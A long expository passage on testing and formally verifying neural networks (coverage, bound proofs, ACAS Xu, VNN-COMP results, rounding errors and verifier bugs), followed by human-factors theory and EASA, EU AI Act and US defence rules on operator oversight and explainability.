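Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing algorithms for generating misleading inputs to also reward activating more varied units, which let them produce test sets with different levels of coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained inputs that looked less natural, and led the network to give a narrower range of answers. The design may explain part of this, because an algorithm that must also raise coverage has less freedom to look for errors. But a developer who generates tests to raise coverage would face the same trade-off.

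Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, suggest a reason for these results. Unlike variables in a program, units in a network have no clear meaning, so coverage of units may be unrelated to the property under test. A reviewer can read a line of code that no test reached, but has nothing comparable to read when no test activated a particular unit.

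### Proving a bound

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to know how large y can get. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. The method bounds each unit separately and doesn't account for both receiving the same x.

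Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost information:

- If x ≥ 0, the second unit gives 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x < 0, the first unit gives 0, so y = −x ≤ 1.

Together these prove that y ≤ 1 for every x in the range.

Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with each added unit. If the network is given a second input, x₂, and a unit that computes ReLU(x₂), that unit can be on or off in each of the two existing cases, which makes four. A third input with its own unit makes eight. In general, n units allow at most 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations are impossible, such as those with both of the original units on, but a verification tool has to work out which ones.

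No known method can quickly verify every ReLU network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that one contributor made by translating logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. Each puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes its network's first output reach 1 while the second stays at or below 0. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this type, which nobody knows how to do.

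Tools can often avoid most of the cases, however. Over the range −1 to 1, each ReLU lies on or below a straight line:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, and the bound may become too loose to prove anything useful. The tool then splits one unit into its on and off cases, recalculates the bounds for each, and repeats this only where necessary. The best current tools work this way and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

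### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a table that gives the right advice for each combination of sensor readings, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It produces a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights and constants.

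Here engineers can write down at least some of what they want. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated ten properties in *Reluplex*. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. Another is that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is more than ten miles away and far slower than the aircraft.

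Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. At first it ignores the ReLU rule and looks for values that satisfy the remaining equations and violate the property. It then repairs the units whose outputs do not match their inputs, and splits a unit into cases only if repeated repairs fail. Reluplex handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Katz and colleagues proved several of the properties and found counterexamples, inputs that violate a property. One counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

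The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

A quarter of the statements were therefore false, even though the networks were trained on a table that already contained the right answers. Not every violation is dangerous. If "clear of conflict" gets the worst score when the intruder is ten miles away, the result is an unnecessary turn. But ordinary testing can easily miss inputs that violate a statement, and the 3/n rule would not have ruled them out.

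The 139 proofs are also narrow in scope. The ten properties cover selected regions of the input space, and none requires a network to agree with the table everywhere, or the table to be right. The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time, whereas a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves in between. Sasaki et al. report on a separate 2026 competition, ARCH-COMP, in which tools analyse the network together with the vehicle or machine it controls.

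### What tools could prove in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The table gives the winner's results on some of the individual sets, which are more informative than the total.

| Network | Weights and constants | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
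|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which advice to give | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Small changes, direction of change, if-then rules | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
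| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

What can be proved about a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG-16 property and only 61.5 per cent of those for the transformers. This is partly because many of the VGG-16 properties allow only a few pixel values to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also multiply and combine values in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who proposed these problems had shrunk the transformers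 to two or three layers. They had also removed the properties that a simple method could prove, so the 61.5 per cent refers to the harder cases.

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal methods were limited either in the number of units or in the number of inputs that could change, and they doubted that such methods would scale to modern networks. Results on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, weaken the case for that doubt but are still consistent with the limits they described. Memory also limits these methods. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a tool that works around this by dividing a network into parts and using what it has proved about one part as an assumption about the next.

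Results on some problems have improved from year to year. On the classifier with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 properties in 2025 and 160 in 2026. But these are local robustness properties, so settling them doesn't show that the classifier will label a new picture correctly. Proofs about the filter for chatbots have a similar limit. Its developers turn a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers and draw a box around them. The box is precisely defined, but it only approximates "everything that means the same". Some points in it may match no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

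### Whether to believe the verdict

A proof about a neural network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its results. Suppose the two-unit network multiplies each unit's output by 3, and x may range from −0.1 to 0.1. In exact arithmetic, y never exceeds 0.3. A computer using the common 64-bit number format gets 0.30000000000000004 for x = 0.1, so the running program exceeds that limit.

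In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard showed how to use rounding errors to find cases where a verification tool's proof fails. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a tool could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. They then searched close to that limit and found small changes that did alter the label when the network ran. They also constructed networks whose rounding errors led a different kind of tool to the wrong verdict. An engineer can guard against such errors by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary, or by using a tool that allows for rounding at every step. The allowance has to cover the computer installed in the aircraft or car, not just the one that ran the proof.

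*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition ran into the same problem. One counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so that it broke the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the entries twice. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV came first on the classifier with 100 classes, with 190 of 200 properties reported as proved. When the organisers allowed for a rounding difference of one millionth, they counted 19 of those verdicts as wrong, and NNV fell to last place. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's conditions exactly and allow a small tolerance only on the output.

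Verification tools also have bugs. In 2025 one set of problems consisted entirely of false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find, yet CORA reported proofs of 18 of them and NeuralSAT of 12. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools returned at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner returned one such verdict. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the proposers had already removed most properties with known counterexamples, so these problems are a weak test for false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other problems.

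Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a "proved" verdict usually requires trusting the tool. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Cheaper proofs

Checkable proofs of ordinary code now take much less work to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify the core of the seL4 operating system. One of the new proofs establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A checking program would have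 rejected an invalid proof, so it does not matter that an AI model wrote this one.

AI has also reduced the work of building tools for verifying neural networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak directed Claude for two months to create Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026 and returned no wrong verdicts in the main track.

Freedom from memory errors is an unusually convenient property to prove, because almost every program should have it and an engineer can state it without knowing what the program is for. For a classifier such as a pedestrian detector, the nearest equivalent is that tiny changes to an image should not alter its label. Easier proof would let engineers check this for more images and larger networks. It would also help with the ordinary code that runs the network, and with learned functions that have a real specification, such as estimates of a part's remaining life.

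For the detector's main task, an AI model could draft a thousand partial rules about pedestrians, and a prover that needs little compute could check each one. Someone would still have to judge whether the rules together cover the wheelchair user whose head is hidden. As proofs take less compute, that judgement becomes a larger share of the remaining work. It may also become more useful, since a developer who thinks of a good partial rule can now find out sooner whether the network obeys it.

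### Average scores and consistent behaviour

Most developers judge a network by its average score on test images, but a network that scores well can still fail when those images are changed slightly. The usual test for this is an attack that keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, within a set limit, to increase the error.

A simple tool, SuperSimple, combines this attack with basic bounds. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with the winner's 1,982. A developer with modest resources can therefore find most of the known violations, but cannot treat a failed attack as good evidence that no violations exist. On a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from such attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

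Ladner and colleagues also give results for image classifiers that developers trained specifically to resist small changes. One of them sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the property allows every value to move by up to 2. That permits as many as 5³⁰⁷² altered pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits, for each original. The results for 10,000 pictures were:

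- The network labelled 8,354 correctly.
- For 6,604 of these, α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label.
- For 658 it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.
- For the remaining 1,092 or so, some permitted change makes the answer wrong.

The network's average score is 83.5 per cent, and 66.0 per cent of its answers are both correct and proved stable. A wider version has a higher average score, 85.4 per cent, but a lower proved share, 60.3 per cent. The tool ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the wider version's pictures, so the true share of its answers that are correct and stable could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. A developer therefore cannot tell from these figures which version is more stable.

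Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognise more than 95 per cent of German signs correctly. The competition tested each network on three images, with five sizes of permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the resulting 45 properties, and no tool proved any of them. Nine images are too few to estimate how common this weakness is.

These counterexamples are also worst cases, because the attack chooses the most damaging combination of changes. Random camera noise would almost never produce such a combination, so 36 out of 45 is not a failure rate on the road. The result matters most if someone might tamper with signs. It is also a warning that a correct answer may depend on details people ignore. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) treats this brittleness as a possible source of hazards, with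 the example of a patch in the scene that makes a detector miss a stop sign.

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out that standard training and average test scores both give every example the same weight, although some errors are far more serious than others. A detector that misses one pedestrian can therefore get the same score as one that mistakes a dustbin for a post. Developers can give serious cases more weight or include more of them, but first they have to decide which cases are serious.

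An average also hides whether errors are predictable. Suppose two systems are each right 97 per cent of the time, but one always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, while the other has a 3 per cent chance of failing each time it answers any question. If each question is asked ten times, the first system will be right all ten times on 97 per cent of the questions, but the second on only about 74 per cent.

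Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) measured this kind of difference in large general-purpose AI models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst. The 86 per cent does not describe everyday use, because the questions were selected from ones that models had got wrong, but the drop of ten points or more comes from the same models on the same material.

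Operators need different habits for the two imaginary systems. They can learn where the first one fails, for example on signs partly covered by snow, and take over there. With the second, a correct answer yesterday is only weak evidence that the same question will be answered correctly today, so operators have to keep checking answers even though they are nearly always right.

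## What operators need to understand, according to human-factors theory and regulators

People are bad at checking answers that are nearly always right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. It still influences research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

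Designers automate a task because they think people do it slowly or unreliably. Bainbridge pointed out that designers then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. People usually end up watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the machine improves.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Taking over from a machine requires both skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. A pilot startled by an alarm has no time to do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may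 require the largest investment in training.

She also argues that because a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A pilot can easily judge the gear warning by glancing at the gear lever, but the operator of a neural network has no written rule to compare the result with, even afterwards.

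Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial experience, and the half-hour figure comes from tasks much duller than flying. An alarm can also spare the operator from watching continuously, but only if the machine can detect its own failure. The terrain computer can detect a missing altimeter reading, but a network that fails to detect a pedestrian may give the empty road a high confidence score and so trigger no alarm.

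### Situation awareness and mental models

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined this "up-to-date picture", or situation awareness, in a way that regulators still use. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who reads 400 feet on the altimeter and sees the gear lever up has perceived the relevant things. Comprehension is realising that the aircraft is too low for an approach with the gear up. Projection is knowing that, descending at 700 feet a minute over level ground, the aircraft has about 34 seconds before it reaches the ground.

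An operator who supervises a neural network needs to notice what it reports, understand why, and predict what it will do next. For example, the driver of an automated car may see that the display shows no pedestrians ahead, understand that low sun is dazzling the camera, and expect the car to miss pedestrians until the road turns. A driver who only notices the empty display may relax, unaware that the car could be missing someone.

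People get from perceiving to projecting by using a mental model, an internal picture of how something works that lets them predict what it will do. A crude model can still be useful, but a wrong one leads to wrong predictions. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it to maximum to warm a cold room faster, but with an ordinary thermostat the room warms at the same rate and then overheats.

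An operator would naturally think of a network that recognises pedestrians as being like a person looking through a windscreen. This mental model usually predicts the network's behaviour well, but an operator relying on it would not expect that the network might be responding to the stripes of a zebra crossing, or that a change to the image too small to see could alter its output.

Endsley's *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) returns to Bainbridge's theme and lists five new ironies. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, though how true this is depends on the date and the task. The other four get worse as AI improves. As a system becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand, compensate less well for its shortcomings, and are less able to identify its limits and biases. As it communicates more naturally, people find it harder to judge how far to trust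 it.

This theory suggests that an operator may need to know:

- what the system is for and what its limits are
- whether present conditions lie inside those limits
- how sure the system is of this particular output
- why it produced that output
- how to take over, and how much time there is to do it

Operators can learn a system's purpose and limits in a classroom. Most of the other information they need changes from minute to minute, so it has to come from a display. Not every system requires operators to have all this information. Pilots, for example, can obey a "pull up" warning without knowing why the computer issued it. Theory cannot settle whether explanations improve people's decisions, so that has to be tested in experiments.

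### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024) turns much of this list into objectives for manufacturers. It is early guidance and not yet law, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects.

The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two kinds, for different audiences. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to trace links between inputs and outputs, find bias in the data and identify the conditions in which the network performs poorly. They can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Operational explainability is for pilots,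 air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

EASA also wants investigators to have enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and to identify when communication between the system and its operator began to break down. That may mean filming operators at their workstations. The agency still asks for evidence beforehand. It asks for learning assurance, its term for the added process that gives confidence in the data, the training and the trained model, as a precondition for explainability.

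How much an operator needs explained depends on who makes the decisions. The table follows the six levels in the 2024 paper.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The operator, with better information | A cockpit display that detects nearby aircraft | No more than for existing displays |
| 1B | The operator, with advice | An adviser that proposes where to divert | Enough to judge the advice |
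| 2A | The system does some tasks under a fixed division; the operator can override it | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Its decisions and actions, so that the two can cooperate |
| 2B | Operator and system share the work and can redivide it | A virtual co-pilot for flights with one pilot | Enough to discuss and dispute a plan |
| 3A | The system; the operator can override it when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
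| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no operator |

The entry for Level 1A is open to dispute. EASA reasons that a better traffic display leaves the pilot's job unchanged, so the existing rules for cockpit displays are enough. But if the network misses an aircraft, the display looks the same as it would if no aircraft were there. A pilot who knew that the network was poor at detecting white gliders against cloud would look out of the window more often. EASA partly covers this gap by expecting its objectives on development explainability, which include monitoring, to apply at every level.

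It also limits what may depend on a network. For now, it will not accept networks trained by supervised learning in software at levels A and B, so the highest level allowed is C, for major failures. For unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, the highest is level D.

The operator's understanding is just as important under the cap, because the classification may depend on what the operator does. Bad diversion advice might count as major rather than hazardous only on the assumption that crews will usually notice it and choose another airport. If so, whatever helps them notice it is part of the safety argument.

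### A diversion at night

The diversion adviser is a good test of these objectives, although EASA mentions it only briefly. In a hypothetical case, an airliner is over the sea at night with a passenger who may be having a heart attack. Airport A is 25 minutes away, B is 40 and C is 55. A machine-learned adviser recommends B.

Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 concern checks on the adviser itself. EXP-05 calls for a monitor that compares the inputs with the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. Suppose the training flights included winds of up to 40 knots and many snowy runways. If Airport A reports snow and a 35-knot wind, each passes a range check. But the network may have trained on hardly any flights with both at once, and only a check on the distribution would reveal this.

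EXP-06 calls for a monitor on the outputs. Ordinary code could confirm that the runway at B is long enough and that the aircraft would land there with its reserve fuel intact. Engineers can write both rules down, so these checks avoid the difficulty Goodloe describes with monitors. The checks would catch a recommendation that broke either rule, but they would not catch a poor recommendation that satisfied both.

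Under EXP-04, the system must indicate its confidence level, based on measurements or an estimate of its uncertainty. Under EXP-07, it must compare that level with a set minimum. If the minimum is 0.8 and tonight's level is 0.7, the adviser should alert the captain.

A score of 0.7 can be hard to interpret. Developers of a pedestrian detector can collect all the images it scored at about 0.7 and count how many contained a pedestrian. If about 70 per cent did, the score is calibrated, and an operator can read it as a probability. Developers can't check a diversion adviser this way, because the flight lands at B and nobody learns what would have happened at A. They could ask a panel of experienced captains what they would have done, but the score would then predict whether captains agree with the adviser, not whether the advice is safe. The captain needs to know which of the two the score predicts.

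EXP-10 to EXP-16 deal with explanations. The manufacturer has to decide which outputs need explaining (EXP-10), present the explanation clearly (EXP-11), and make it relevant, meaning that the pilot can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). This captain will probably want to know why the adviser rejected the nearest airport. The adviser could explain this in one line, "A: crosswind 33 knots on arrival, limit 30", which the crew can check against the weather report.

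EASA suggests six kinds of content that might go further:

- the goal, such as reaching a hospital soonest rather than landing soonest
- the assumptions and context behind the training
- the usual reasoning, with the steps or the weight given to each factor
- the circumstances the system took into account
- any trade-off between risk, cost and operational needs
- the sources of the data

The last can matter a great deal. If the 33 knots come from a 50-minute-old report, the captain can ask the tower for the current wind. The agency notes that two human pilots already need to know whether they are using the same weather source.

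EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations, and EXP-16 lets the pilot ask for more detail when needed. The one-line reason should appear before the captain decides, and the rest can be given on request. In a time-critical situation, according to the paper, there is no benefit in explaining anything until afterwards. For a system that acts by itself, the paper recommends telling the crew in advance about anything that affects the flight. Its example is lowering the undercarriage, which changes how the aircraft performs and could startle a crew who did not expect it.

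Pilots who learn in training how a system works can figure out in flight why the system behaves as it does, without being told. EASA calls this latent explainability. It amounts to a mental model built deliberately through training, and in an emergency it may be the only kind of explanation that takes no extra time to read.

### What an explanation costs

Under EXP-13, the manufacturer chooses how detailed explanations are. According to the paper, a detailed explanation has a "significant cognitive cost" and may hinder the operator in a critical situation, while a terse one may leave the operator without enough understanding. If the adviser gave all six kinds of content for all three airports, the captain would have 18 items to read. At five seconds each, that takes a minute and a half, during which an airliner flying at 480 knots covers 12 nautical miles. The captain also has to deal with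 the cabin crew and air traffic control in that time.

EASA would let the designer set an explanation's level of detail, the pilot adjust it (EXP-14), or the system adapt it to the situation within fixed limits. It sensibly proposes less detail when time is short and more for novices. It also proposes to take account of trust, because someone who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation. This is harder to defend, because a captain who has received 200 good recommendations in fair weather will trust the adviser and would then get the least information on the first night of snow and wind. It would be better to base the level of detail on how unfamiliar the conditions are.

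The paper lists building the operator's trust among the purposes of operational explainability, but it also recognises that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust, and should not. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledged that operators may trust a system too much or too little. The captain should trust the adviser on ordinary nights but doubt it on this one.

The five attributes that EASA wants to assess are understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. EASA gives a page or more of suggestions for the first four combined, but only one sentence, EXP-17, covers validity. It requires the manufacturer to ensure that the explanation is valid, without suggesting how.

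This is the hardest attribute to achieve with a neural network. Anyone can check whether the crosswind at A exceeds the limit, but it is much harder to establish that the crosswind is why the network rejected A. The network may have ranked A low because few training flights diverted there, and a separate program may then have selected the crosswind as a plausible reason. The explanation would be accurate about the weather but wrong about why the network ranked A low. A captain who believed it would expect A to move to the top of the list when the wind dropped, and it might not.

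EXP-18 requires training and procedures for when a monitor reports a problem, and EXP-19 requires the system to inform operators of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Where appropriate, the manufacturer may also let operators switch the function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. Switching off a diversion adviser is a reasonable fallback, since crews chose airports without one for decades. But Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies here too, so a crew that has always received a ranked list of airports may be slow to draw one up without help.

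Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, cockpit software designed to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Made by the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, it is one of ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the software is meant to make its reasoning traceable, but this does not establish that crews can follow that reasoning under pressure.

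### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, known as NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft and air traffic management.

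The proposal addresses one of Endsley's ironies, that operators cannot keep an accurate mental model of a system that keeps changing, by prohibiting the system from learning during operation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that developers must instead train the model offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. A smaller version of the problem remains, because the adviser may rank airports differently after an update. Crews who had learned how it usually ranks them would need to be told about the change.

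In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a tougher position. It considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use, and it wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. Applied strictly, this would rule out most deep neural networks. EASA instead accepts that it may not be possible to understand a system's processing well enough, and asks for extra protection against the remaining risk, such as a monitor with a conventional backup.

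These positions differ on what can replace understanding how the network works internally. The advantage of the pilots' demand is that a person who understands the reasoning can object to it before anything goes wrong. The agency's approach works only where engineers can define a safe boundary. With the diversion adviser, for example, the captain must still choose among three airports that all pass the fuel and runway checks.

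### When no operator is present

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3, where the operator may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two arrangements for this level. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person.

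Remote oversight is an extreme form of the situation Bainbridge warned about. The person on the ground has not been following the flight and may be responsible for several others, so the alert has to include what the aircraft is doing, what has gone wrong and how much time remains. An explanation that only adds detail for an attentive pilot would not be enough.

Delegated oversight removes the problem of attention, but its designers have to write down what an experienced person would notice. They can do this for fuel and height, but trying to define when a recommendation looks odd raises the problem Goodloe identifies with runtime monitors. The designers then need, years before the situation arises, the understanding that the pilot would have had.

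### The European AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include safety components of transport infrastructure and of products such as surgical robots. Two of the Act's articles concern what people must be able to understand.

Article 13 covers the information that accompanies a system. This information is for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so the instructions go to a hospital and not directly to its surgeons. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

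Article 14 covers the person who oversees the system. Its opening, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be enabled to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
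- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Statutes rarely mention automation bias, and its inclusion here suggests that the legislators had read some of the research. But knowing about the bias does not remove it, and a radiologist who knows that people rely too heavily on software may still accept a wrong result at the end of a long shift.

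The word "enabled" means that a manufacturer can comply by making understanding possible, even if a particular overseer never acquires it. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, it sets no examination and leaves deployers to judge what competence is necessary.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, so Article 14 has no enforcement record. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amends the AI Act and the basic law on civil aviation. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

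For aircraft, Article 108 requires regulators to take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. Article 14 would therefore affect a pilot with a diversion adviser mostly through EASA's objectives, which are much more specific about confidence and explanations.

### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

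The directive calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Training and doctrine must also enable operators and commanders to understand how the system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are in realistic operational conditions. The armed services must certify that operators have received this training.

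The directive does not require the weapon to explain why it selected a particular target. An explanation would be little use to someone who is not going to intervene. The commander needs to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to activate the weapon in a particular place at a particular time. By then, the commander has to know the weapon's limits and predict whether the surroundings will stay within them until it stops. An autonomous weapon may not leave anyone time to ask for details, as EASA's captain can during a flight.

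"Realistic operational conditions" is stronger wording than anything in Article 14, and it suits systems that enemies will try to mislead. The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague because the right level depends on the weapon and its use. For example, when a weapon intercepts incoming missiles, there is no time for a person to consider each one.

### Who checks that the operator knows

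| What the operator needs to know | EASA, Issue 2 | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | From training | From instructions to the deployer; the overseer must be able to understand limits | From training in realistic conditions |
| Whether conditions are inside the limits | From monitors and warnings | By watching for anomalies | From feedback on system status |
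| How sure this output is | A confidence level, shown as needed | Overall accuracy only | Not specified |
| Why the system produced it | An explanation suited to the task and the time available | Help with interpretation, and explanation where applicable | Not specified |
| How to take over | Procedures, training and override | Override and a safe stop | Procedures for deactivation |
| Proof that the operator knows this | Some user trials at Level 2, but no set pass mark | None; the deployer must assign competent people | Certification that training took place |

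All three concentrate on making information available. An objective in EASA's guidance for Level 2 comes closest to measuring understanding. It suggests user trials to show that the system's representation of a situation matches the operator's awareness of it. A match is useful, but both could be wrong about the same thing, for example if the adviser and the captain are both relying on an old weather report.

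A training certificate shows that someone attended a course and perhaps passed a test at the end. It gives little indication of what that person will remember if the system first fails two years later.

Endsley developed a more direct test of operators, in which the experimenter freezes a flight simulator at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what was happening and what would have happened next. The answers can then be checked against the simulator. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "loss of situation awareness" often just renames the error it is supposed to explain. Endsley's test partly meets this objection, because a score taken before anything goes wrong does not depend on hindsight. However, freezing the simulator interrupts the task, and after a few questions pilots may start to memorise whatever they expect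 to be asked about.

Testing a captain's mental model of the adviser requires predictions. An examiner could describe a series of situations and, before revealing the answers, ask the captain what the adviser will recommend in each and whether to follow it. A captain who answers correctly for nine ordinary nights but wrongly for the one with snow and a strong wind would score 90 per cent without understanding the adviser's most important limit.

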